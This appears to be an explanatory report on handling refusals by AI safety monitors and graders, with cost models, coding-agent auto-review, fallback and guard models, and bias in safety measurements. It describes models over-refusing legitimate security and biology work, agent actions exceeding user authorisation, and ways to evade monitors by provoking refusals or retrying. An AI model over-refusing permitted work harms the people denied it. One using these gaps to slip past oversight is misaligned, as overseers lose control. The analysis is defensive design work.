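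Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, had a similar experience when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of his team's software. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), he writes that he can think of no security benefit in refusing to help a team find flaws in its own code. But the software is open source, so an attacker could submit the same code with the same request, and the providers could not have known from the code that the request came from its owners. They may still have been wrong to refuse, particularly if Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which Ng's team used instead, could find the same flaws.

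The Hugging Face attack complicates the arguments both for and against guardrails. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, used it to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble, and he was right that guardrails hindered the defence. But the attackers were also American models, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and reduced the models' own refusals. Willison (2026), a programmer's running commentary on the case, concludes that without such guardrails the best models will find an exploit if one exists. That is a reason to keep guardrails on models that anyone can use. Willison also quotes a dissenting security researcher, Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with the right software around it could have broken into most networks. If Ptacek is right, the filters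 prevent less harm than the attack suggests.

Hugging Face's statement describes a gap that defenders should plan for, but adds that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, was more critical in his interview with Forlini. He called the leading American companies' models dangerous to rely on during an attack.

Most of this dispute concerns requests for substantial help, such as decoding malware or finding flaws. Monitoring requires much less help. If an attacker submits a threat or a piece of malicious code and receives only the word "unsafe", the attacker gains almost nothing to misuse, so H is small and the case for blocking is weak. H is not quite zero, because an attacker could keep altering the code until the verdict changed to "safe" and then use that version. A provider could limit this by watching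 for many near-identical submissions, while still classifying the first one.

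## Should a refused item be blocked, passed or sent to a person?

Some refusals would remain even if providers relaxed their filters for monitoring, so the marketplace would still need a rule for refused messages. It can deliver them, block them or have a person read them. The best choice depends on how likely a refused message is to be harmful and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each option

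Let p be the probability that a refused message is harmful, which the marketplace can estimate by having people read a sample. Let L be the cost of delivering a harmful message, B the cost of blocking a harmless one and R the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

Passing a refused message costs p × L on average, because the marketplace pays L only if the message is harmful. Blocking costs (1 − p) × B, and a review costs R whatever the message contains. Blocking is cheaper than passing when p × L > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

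p > B / (B + L)

For example, if a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the marketplace should prefer blocking to passing once p exceeds 1%.

p is 7.5% for the monitor that wrongly refuses 12.2% of harmless messages. Suppose that a wrongful block carries a loss of 10 units and a review carries a loss of 5.

| Cost of a missed harm | Pass | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
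| 1,000 | 75 | 9.25 | 5 | Review |
| 50 | 3.75 | 9.25 | 5 | Pass |

The seller's threat to visit the buyer's home probably belongs in the first row, and a misleading advertisement in the second. The marketplace can't sort refused messages perfectly because it has no verdict on them, but it may have clues such as the provider's refusal category or a severity rating.

The best choice changes if the monitor makes fewer false refusals. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, p is 91% and the loss from blocking is only 0.9 per message, so blocking is better than review in both rows.

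Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between R / L and 1 − R / B. When L, the loss from a missed harm, is 1,000, the range is 0.5% to 50%. When L is 50, it is 10% to 50%.

The classic source for this kind of calculation is Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Researchers call this ability the reject option. The system should classify an input only if the most probable class is probable enough, and the cut-off depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this penalty-based version of the problem.

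Chow's reject option is for items the system is uncertain about, but a monitor may refuse a blunt threat that it could easily have classified. The marketplace therefore has to apply the rule after the refusal, using its own estimate of p instead of the monitor's confidence.

That estimate may be wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. How much an error matters depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. If a missed harm has a loss of 1,000, the marketplace should choose review whether the true p is 2% or 40%. If the loss is 50, an estimate of 7.5% favours passing the item, but a true value of 11% would favour review.

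### When there are more refusals than reviewers

If each review takes two minutes, 13,059 refusals a day require about 435 hours of review, or 54 people working eight-hour shifts. The monitor with the 0.1% false refusal rate produces 1,080 refusals a day, which require 36 hours, or four to five people.

Suppose the marketplace has five reviewers, who can read 1,200 messages a day between them. If it held every message the worse monitor refused until someone read it, the backlog would grow by nearly 12,000 messages a day. Most of the held messages would never reach the buyer, so the marketplace would in effect be blocking them without having chosen to.

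It therefore needs an automatic default for the messages that reviewers can't get to, and that default determines which messages they should read first. If the marketplace blocks the rest, a review is useful because it can release a harmless message, so reviewers should start with the refusals least likely to be harmful. In a category where p is 7.5%, each review saves 4.25 compared with blocking, but where p is 45% it saves only 0.5. If the marketplace delivers the rest, reviewers should start with the refusals most likely to be harmful.

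Automated review can reduce the load much further, as it does for coding agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use. In its Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides on requests to go beyond those limits, which would otherwise wait for the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

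- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and asked the user about three.

A person who spent two minutes on each request would need 24 hours to review 720 requests and six minutes to review three. The marketplace could similarly send refused messages to another model before sending any to a person.

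### What human reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers catch every harmful message. If they miss a share m of them, the expected loss from a review is R + p × m × L. With L at 1,000 for a missed harm and p at 7.5%, that is 5 + 75m. This stays below the 9.25 expected loss from blocking only if m is under 5.7%, so reviewers would have to catch more than 94% of harmful messages.

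Human reviewers can do far worse than an automated monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected Claude Code's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

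If the marketplace's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful messages, a review would cost about 70, nearly as much as delivering everything. They should catch more than that. The testers in the study saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, didn't know what the study was measuring and weren't working on their own projects. The marketplace's reviewers know why each message is in the queue, and about 1 in 13 of the messages they see is harmful. Anthropic was also using the study's results to justify replacing approval prompts with its classifier.

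The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over, since reading refused messages all day is also repetitive. The marketplace could measure m by mixing known harmful messages into the queue, and shorten shifts if reviewers start to miss them.

### Alternatives to simply passing or blocking

Whichever rule the marketplace chooses, its database should store "no verdict" as a third state alongside "safe" and "unsafe", and record the cause. A separate field should record what happened to the message. Staff can then find every message that went out without a verdict, which is impossible if the software stores "safe" to deliver it. LiteLLM's judge keeps the two separate when it lets a response through but records `guardrail_failed_to_respond`.

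A recorded block may not have taken effect. In alerts from OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, the field `request_paused` is true if OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions.

There are several ways to handle a message in the "no verdict" state.

**Holding the item until someone reviews it** delays it and takes up the reviewer's time. A held item also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no one reviews it by then, or it may sit in the queue indefinitely.

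The marketplace could **pass a refused message with reduced permissions**, delivering it with a warning and with its links and attachments disabled. This lowers L for many scams by making them harmless, but it does little about threats, because the words themselves do the harm.

Claude Code uses a version of this for subagents, which are agents that the main agent delegates work to. When a subagent finishes, a classifier reviews its full record. If a provider's safety check refuses that review, Claude Code still returns the results, but warns the main agent that the work is unreviewed and should be treated as untrusted, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier has already checked the subagent's individual actions, which reduces the risk, but the protection depends on the main agent heeding the warning.

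**A system can pass a refused item now and review it later.** OpenAI's misalignment monitoring reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the check runs, though the monitoring can stop its next step. OpenAI describes a flag as a call for someone to check what the agent did, not as proof that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. A marketplace could likewise treat a refusal as a reason to look at a message without accusing its sender.

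With this approach, the harm may happen before the stop. A stop does not undo earlier actions, so OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential ones. It also tells them what to do after a stop: halt further actions in that conversation, preserve the records, have someone compare what the agent did with the intended work, and not retry automatically. For some requests, the system sends alerts but can't stop the conversation, and an alert may arrive without a reason.

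Suppose that a tenth of the harm from a marketplace message occurs before a reviewer reaches it. With a missed harm at 1,000 and p at 7.5%, delivering first adds 7.5 to the expected loss for each review, bringing the total to 12.5, which is more than the loss from blocking. With a missed harm at 50, it adds only about 0.4, but passing the message without any review gives a lower expected loss. Delivering first and reviewing later makes most sense when a delay would itself cause a large loss, or when reviewers read only a sample to check that p has not risen.

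### How coding agents handle a missing verdict

Coding agents take both reversible and irreversible actions, and L is small for actions that are easy to undo. If p is 7.5% and wrongly blocking an action has a loss of 10, passing is better than blocking when L, the loss from missed harm, is less than about 123.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, but many actions never reach it. The user's own rules apply first. Claude Code then automatically approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project, and sends the rest to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits can skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control, which keeps a history of the files. This exemption does not cover shell commands, web requests or changes outside the project.

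Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. The command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, which does no harm if there are none. Before running such a command, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work and shows the classifier what it found.

Fixed rules also reduce the number of decisions that a refusal can disrupt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own network policy for Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A list of addresses settles the first two cases, so a refusal by the reviewing agent can affect only the unfamiliar destinations.

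The table compares how the two products respond when their reviewer denies an action or fails to judge it. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| Event | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges the action unsafe | Denies it; Claude looks for another way | Denies it; Codex must find a materially safer way or ask the user |
| Repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, asks the user to approve actions | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, ends the turn |
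| The reviewer is unavailable or times out | Does not run the action; Claude can try again | Reports a timeout separately from a denial |
| The reviewer's answer is unreadable | Does not run the action; a retry usually works | Not listed separately |
| A provider's safety check refuses the review | Does not run the action; a retry will not help | Not listed separately |

Both products seem to fail closed for the actions they review. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced an early version of Codex's reviewer, made it fail closed on timeouts, malformed output and any other review error. OpenAI now has Codex tell the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that an action is unsafe, so the action can stay blocked without the agent assuming it is unsafe.

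Anthropic makes the same distinction for refusals. When a safety check blocks the classifier's request, Claude Code denies the action but tells Claude that the denial is not a judgment of the action and that it should move on to other tasks. Earlier versions sent Claude the same message as when the classifier judged an action unsafe, and counted the refusal towards the limit on repeated denials. Three refusals in a row could therefore have paused auto mode even if the classifier had not judged any action unsafe.

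The limit is meant to stop an agent from retrying until the reviewer makes a mistake. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Leaving refusals out of the count does not create this risk, because the action never runs after a refusal. In a system that failed open, a single refusal would let the action run.

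Anthropic also argues that failing closed causes little disruption. The same classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, and Claude usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block because it finds another way to do the task. This argument is much weaker for refusals. The safety check reacts to content already in the conversation, so it will react again at the next action. An agent investigating a break-in, with attack commands in its history, could lose every action that requires the classifier's approval. The user can start a fresh conversation or switch to a mode that asks for approval, but only after someone notices the problem.

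That may not happen quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't list these actions under "Recently denied", where it records genuine blocks. The user has to read the text under the action to learn that the classifier gave no verdict. In an unattended run, Claude keeps working without the action, so the run could finish with steps missing. Failing closed can therefore go unnoticed, though it is still safer than silently letting unchecked actions through.

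### Separate rules for outages

An outage is unrelated to a message's content, so p stays at the ordinary 1% and a different rule applies. If a missed harm is set at 50, the expected loss per message is 0.5 for passing and 9.9 for blocking, so the marketplace should clearly deliver the message. If a missed harm is set at 1,000, the expected loss from passing rises to 10, almost the same as from blocking.

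Holding messages also works better during an outage than after a refusal. When the service returns, the monitor can check the held messages itself, so the marketplace's messages are delayed but it doesn't have to pay reviewers. After a refusal, waiting usually doesn't help, because the monitor is likely to refuse the same message again.

Even so, an outage rule needs a limit. When Claude Code uses a check that runs on Anthropic's servers, it denies any action that gets no verdict and sometimes waits before letting Claude try again. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn and lets the user decide what to do next. The marketplace might similarly alert staff after a few minutes, before the backlog grows too large or too many unchecked messages have gone out.

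### When people provoke refusals on purpose

People who write monitored content may try to provoke refusals. The cost model uses a fixed p, but p can change once people learn how the marketplace responds to refusals.

If the marketplace fails open, anyone who can trigger a refusal has a way around the monitor. For the monitor that refuses 4% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless ones, p is 29%. If half of the harmful messages it now judges began to trigger refusals too, the number of harmful messages refused each day would rise from about 41 to about 521, and p would rise to 84%. A marketplace that chose to pass refused messages when p was 29% would then deliver more than 500 harmful messages a day without a verdict.

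This is a strong argument against failing open on refusals when the writer benefits from getting the content through, as scammers do. It is weaker when the writers are trusted employees and the monitor is only looking for accidents.

Failing closed lets people disrupt the service by provoking refusals. On the marketplace, a sender who does this mostly blocks their own message, but they can affect others through anything that users share. If the monitor reads a whole conversation, one person's message can block the other person's replies. If all refused messages go into one review queue, 1,000 provoked refusals take up 33 hours of reviewers' time and delay the review of genuine threats.

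The marketplace can contain this by limiting how much of the queue any one sender can fill and by checking each message separately when a conversation triggers a refusal. It should be careful about penalising senders automatically, because a buyer who reports a threat may have to quote it. Claude Code reduces the problem by removing the contents of files and web pages from its classifier's input, so hostile text in them cannot manipulate the classifier directly. A message monitor cannot do the same, because it has to judge text written by outsiders.

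## How can a system still get a verdict after the first model refuses?

When a model gives no verdict on a message, the marketplace can pass the message, block it or send it for review. But it can often still get a verdict by asking a different model, which leaves less work for its reviewers. It has four main ways to do this.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
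| Fallback model | Filter blocks that do not affect the second model | A second call for each refused message | Refusals written as ordinary text; a substitute with unknown error rates |
| Guard model | Refusals by chat models | A GPU to run it on, and time to test it | Wrong verdicts, especially on unfamiliar material |
| Open-weight model on the operator's machines | Provider filters and account suspensions | Expensive hardware and staff to maintain it | Refusals that the model learned in training |
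| Verified access to hosted models | Filters in one field, such as cybersecurity | An application, security requirements and usually data retention | Refusals in every other field |

### Fallback models

Anthropic can switch to a fallback model on its own servers, through a feature that is still in beta. To use it, the marketplace adds a `fallbacks` setting to its request. If the setting is "default", Anthropic uses the model it recommends for that category of refusal. The marketplace can instead name up to three models, which Anthropic tries in order.

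In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The program receives a single response with status 200. The `model` field names Opus 4.8, and a block in the content records which model declined, which took over, and the refusal category. If every model on the list declines, the program receives the last model's refusal.

The system switches to another model only when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks the request. Rate limits, overloads and server errors on the first model are returned to the marketplace. A refusal that the model writes itself is also returned, because it arrives as an ordinary answer. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal has no recommended fallback.

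The fallback model also has its own rate limit. When it reaches that limit or is overloaded, Anthropic skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly. An attacker could therefore flood the monitor with messages that provoke refusals, use up the fallback's capacity, and leave other people's refused messages without a verdict. Anthropic tells customers to set the fallback's limits for the number of refusals they expect, but an attack would produce more.

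After a switch, Anthropic may send later turns in the conversation directly to the fallback for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. This matters little if the marketplace submits each message separately. If its monitor follows a whole dispute, a refusal over one threat can send later messages to the fallback, including harmless ones that the first model would have judged. These later responses contain no block marking the switch, because no model declined on that turn, but the `usage.iterations` list reliably shows every model that ran. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that statistics will be wrong if a program attributes results to the model it requested.

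If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text that the first model had already written. A monitor that writes an explanation before its label could then produce a verdict that is partly the work of each model. Without streaming, the fallback starts over, which is better for a monitor.

Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current models, which makes it an obvious choice for screening 100,000 messages a day. A marketplace that uses it has to retry refused messages from its own program, using either Anthropic's software library or custom code. The marketplace also doesn't get the discount that Anthropic gives after other models' refusals, which refunds the extra cost of loading a long prompt into a second model. For short messages the difference should be small, and the greater risk is that a developer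 assumes server-side fallback covers every Claude model.

Batches don't support server-side fallback either. A batched request that includes the `fallbacks` setting returns an error, so researchers who grade safety tests in batches have to collect the refused items and resubmit them.

Even where the feature works, it applies only to requests that include the setting. Bricken and colleagues note that developers forget it in places such as retry buttons and subagent calls. A retry handler without a fallback is particularly unhelpful because it handles the requests most likely to need one.

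### Why a substitute needs its own error rates

A fallback model judges the messages that the first model refused, and the harmful share can be far higher among these than across the whole marketplace. Suppose the fallback catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows how often its "safe" verdicts would be wrong.

| Messages the fallback judges | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share of its "safe" verdicts |
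|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.1% |
| Those refused by a monitor with a 12.2% false refusal rate | 981 | 12,078 | 0.8% |
| Those refused by a monitor with a 0.1% false refusal rate | 981 | 99 | 51% |

In the last row, the fallback misses 98 harmful messages and clears 94 harmless ones, so about half of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. The marketplace could have people read all 192, which would take about six and a half hours a day at two minutes each, but only if its database still shows that the first model refused them.

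The fallback's 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate may not hold for refused messages. Harmless messages that trigger a refusal often resemble harmful ones, like the buyer's complaint that quotes the seller's threat, and the fallback may wrongly flag them because of the same words. If it flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, the monitor in the middle row would produce about 2,400 false alarms a day instead of about 600. The fallback might also catch more of the harmful messages than usual, because refused messages tend to be blunt.

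The marketplace can measure both rates by having people label a sample of refused messages and then running the fallback on the same messages. With 200 harmful messages in the sample, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Those measurements apply only to the model the marketplace tested. With the "default" setting, Anthropic can change its recommended fallbacks without the customer changing any code, and it does not publish the routing for each model. That is convenient for a chatbot, but a monitor should probably have a specific fallback model set in advance. Anthropic says it offers this option so that customers can pin a model they have already approved for the job.

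A provider can also switch models without being asked. OpenAI's products sometimes route requests to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse, according to the company's troubleshooting guide. A security team should therefore record which model produced each verdict.

### Guard models

A guard model is less likely to refuse, because its developers trained it to label conversations rather than take part in them. Meta's Llama Guard 4 answers "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a category. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", which the operator has to treat as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the operator and reasons about it before answering.

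Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced on 4 August, takes the most restricted approach. The operator asks a yes/no question about the content, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the program lets the model generate a single token (a word or part of a word). It then reads the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no":

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

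A model limited to one token cannot write a refusal message, but the program around it can still treat a missing verdict as a pass. The sample code in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* starts "yes" and "no" at the same very low default value, then looks for them among the 20 most likely tokens. If it finds neither, the score is exactly 0.5, and the content counts as safe because the code flags only scores above 0.5. This case should be rare with a model trained to answer yes or no, and a developer can rule it out by checking that at least one of the words was present.

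Published accuracy figures for guard models need some caution, since most comparisons come from people with a guard of their own to promote. They usually report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

By Mistral's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard both average 84.9% on text benchmarks, Qwen3Guard averages 84.0% and Llama Guard 4 averages 69.1%. Two papers that present rival guards report similar results. *Safety Reconstructed* reports 82.8% for Qwen3Guard, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports 65.5% for Llama Guard 4 on harmful requests and 64.4% on harmful responses. In *RealGuard*, Llama Guard 4 missed 36% of the harmful requests and 47% of the harmful responses.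 The three sources are promoting different products, so their rough agreement makes these figures more credible.

Llama Guard 4 does better at leaving harmless messages alone. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 4 correctly passed 93% of them, while WildGuard, a guard model with one of the highest F1 scores, passed 77%.

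Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis does not sell a guard and says it conducted the analysis independently, but it ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several models in it. Its main conclusion is that no guard is best for every use, because some catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones. It recommends accepting more false alarms in areas such as child safety and fewer on consumer chat services.

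A benchmark F1 score is also a poor guide to performance on the marketplace, because F1 depends on how common harmful items are. Suppose a guard catches 85% of harmful items and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. On a benchmark that is half harmful, its F1 is 85%. On the marketplace, where 1,000 of the 100,000 daily messages are harmful, it would flag 850 harmful messages and 14,850 harmless ones, and its F1 would fall to about 10%. As with fallback models, the marketplace needs to test a guard on its own messages that the first model refused.

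### How guard models handle biology

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (August 2026) shows how badly guards can perform on specialised material. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, took 40 routine research tasks and 33 disguised threats from its own benchmark. The threats included pathogen genomes altered to hide what they were. LatchBio gave each of six guards every task three times, with the data files included as text, and took the majority verdict.

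The next table shows those results alongside Mistral's scores on two general benchmarks. The sizes and the answers on custom policies come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, and from Mistral.

| Guard model | Parameters | Accepts a custom policy | F1, WildGuardTest | F1, ToxicChat | Biology threats caught | Routine biology flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | No | 74% | 51% | 76% | 55% |
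| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | No | 88% | 76% | Not stated | 35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Yes | 87% | 80% | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Yes | 88% | 84% | 24% at its strictest setting | More than half at that setting |

Llama Guard 4 was the most accurate of the six, with 58% of its verdicts correct, but it was only 1.4 times as likely to flag a threat as to flag routine research. For gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio was about 0.9, so its flags were essentially uninformative. Shieldstral gave the routine tasks higher danger scores, on average, than the threats, so no threshold could have made it useful. LatchBio had earlier found that hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine biology more often than disguised threats.

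The guards seem to have reacted to names. Four routine tasks, including a gene drive to control malaria and a set of tools for editing *Salmonella*, were each flagged by five of the six guards. A second guard would mostly have repeated the first one's mistake on these tasks. Karne similarly found that monitors often miss the same harmful requests.

The categories were no more reliable than the verdicts. Llama Guard 4 has a category for weapons of mass destruction, but used it 34 times on legitimate research and only three times on threats. It flagged most of the threats as "Code Interpreter Abuse", probably because the tasks contained scripts and data files. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive "Sexual Content". An operator who assigns reviewers by category would have sent many of these items to the wrong people.

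WildGuard sometimes gave no verdict. When given long genetic sequences, it repeated lines such as "Harmful transcription: no" or output invented sequences. A program that searches for "no" could interpret the repeated line as "safe", so a system that switches to a guard model still needs a strict parser.

The test was hard because most of the guards' developers did not train them for genome files. It also included only 33 threats, so one task moves the catch rate by three points. The write-up contains an error, giving NVIDIA's Nemotron guard an overall score of about 28% when the two rates it reports for that model work out to 52%. The test is strong evidence against using these guards alone to screen biology, but weak evidence about how they handle threats and scams on a marketplace, which are much closer to the material in the general benchmarks.

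### An open-weight model on the operator's own machines

A general-purpose open-weight model can do work that is too complicated for a guard. GLM-5.2, for example, reconstructed an intrusion at Hugging Face from thousands of log entries. Running the model on the operator's own machines removes the provider's filters and the risk of account suspension, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, and it refused most of the harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. Before buying hardware to run a model, an operator should test how often it refuses the material the operator needs it to process.

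The hardware needed depends mainly on the model's size. Shieldstral is available only for self-hosting and fits on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. At the same precision of two bytes per parameter, a 500-billion-parameter model needs a terabyte of memory for its weights alone, which takes several of today's largest GPUs. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut that memory to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

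Those machines cost money whether or not any messages arrive, whereas a hosted model charges by use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model. If each refused message takes 500 tokens with its instructions, 1,080 messages a day would cost about $4 at that rate, and 13,059 would cost about $52. A server for a very large model would almost certainly cost more, so self-hosting one only for refused messages rarely saves money, though it may if the same machines also screen the other messages or do other work.

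The operator also has to update the software that serves the model, fix security problems and keep spare capacity in case its own machines crash, which would leave it without verdicts just as an outage at a provider would. But the model changes only when the operator changes it, so error rates measured in January still describe the same model in June, although the messages may have changed.

Privacy is often the better reason to self-host. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic may keep flagged data for longer than 30 days. Monitors send an unusual amount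 of material that is likely to be flagged. A company whose attack logs contain live passwords, or whose users' messages contain home addresses, may prefer to keep that data on its own machines.

### Verified access to less filtered models

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers use hosted models with looser cybersecurity filters. The table shows the terms as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, its equivalent programme.

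| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; reviewed with the US government |
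| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | None stated |

Most security monitors would belong in Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, as would an investigation like Hugging Face's. Two days is a long wait during an attack, so a security team should apply before it needs access. Anthropic says ordinary triage of security alerts does not require the programme, but a team whose triage monitor keeps refusing to analyse real malware may still want it.

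Anthropic's programme covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku is again not included, so a team that screens alerts with Haiku would have to move at least the refused alerts to a more expensive model. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Customers who use it through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval.

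Applicants to Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and confirm certain security measures. One of these measures restricts API keys, the passwords that programs such as monitors use. Until 15 December, keys must expire within seven days. After that date, the programme accepts no API keys, and programs will need short-lived credentials that renew automatically. A monitor that isn't updated in time will be unable to log in and get verdicts.

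Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key. For organisations, a workspace or account owner applies, and OpenAI may also check the business, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. After approval, the owner must still turn on access for particular users or projects.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, which needs Daybreak Red. A team with Blue access would therefore face the standard filters again if it upgraded its monitor to GPT-6.2 Sol. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, the standard filters also apply to any request that does not name an access tier, even if the customer has approval.

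Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which a customer has to request separately for each organisation.

Both programmes are meant for a company's own security work. Anthropic requires separate approval for security products and services that a company offers to others, and aims to handle these requests in about a week. It does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model. OpenAI excludes customer-facing traffic from Daybreak and refers companies with such traffic to a partner programme. A firm that sells alert monitoring to other businesses therefore cannot rely on approval for its own security work to cover its customers' alerts.

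Access can also end suddenly. OpenAI's contract allows it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI has removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Both companies warn that approved customers may still see some refusals, so a monitor with verified access still needs a fallback.

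Verification in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company and can show biosafety controls. None of these programmes relaxes the filters for threats or harassment. The marketplace would still need a fallback, a guard model or a model of its own to get a verdict on the seller's message.

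## How do refusals distort safety measurements, and how can an operator detect them?

When a model that grades a safety test refuses to judge an answer, that answer gets no grade. The missing grade is easy to overlook because a program can still average the others.

### How missing grades bias a result

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a chat model and has a second model, the grader, label each answer harmful or harmless. The grader refuses to label 80 answers and labels 46 of the other 920 harmful. The measured rate of harmful answers depends on how the researcher treats the grader's 80 refusals.

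| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Calculation | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 46 / 920 | 5.0% |
| Count them as harmless | 46 / 1,000 | 4.6% |
| Count them as harmful | (46 + 80) / 1,000 | 12.6% |

Dropping the refusals means assuming that the refused answers are harmful exactly as often as the rest. That is unlikely, because graders tend to refuse the worst material. An answer with working instructions for a weapon is more likely to trigger a filter than one in which the tested model declined. If three quarters of the 80 refused answers are harmful, the true rate is 10.6%, more than twice the rate the researcher would get by dropping them.

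The ordinary margin of error for 46 harmful answers out of 920 is about 1.4 percentage points either way, which accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for the missing grades.

Missing grades can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the grader refuses only 10 of a second model's 1,000 answers and finds 59 harmful ones among the other 990. Excluding the refusals, the second model's rate is 6.0%, so the first model looks safer at 5.0%. But when the refused answers are included, the second model's rate could be between 5.9% and 6.9%, and the first model's between 4.6% and 12.6%. The first model may have scored better only because the grader refused to grade its most explicit answers.

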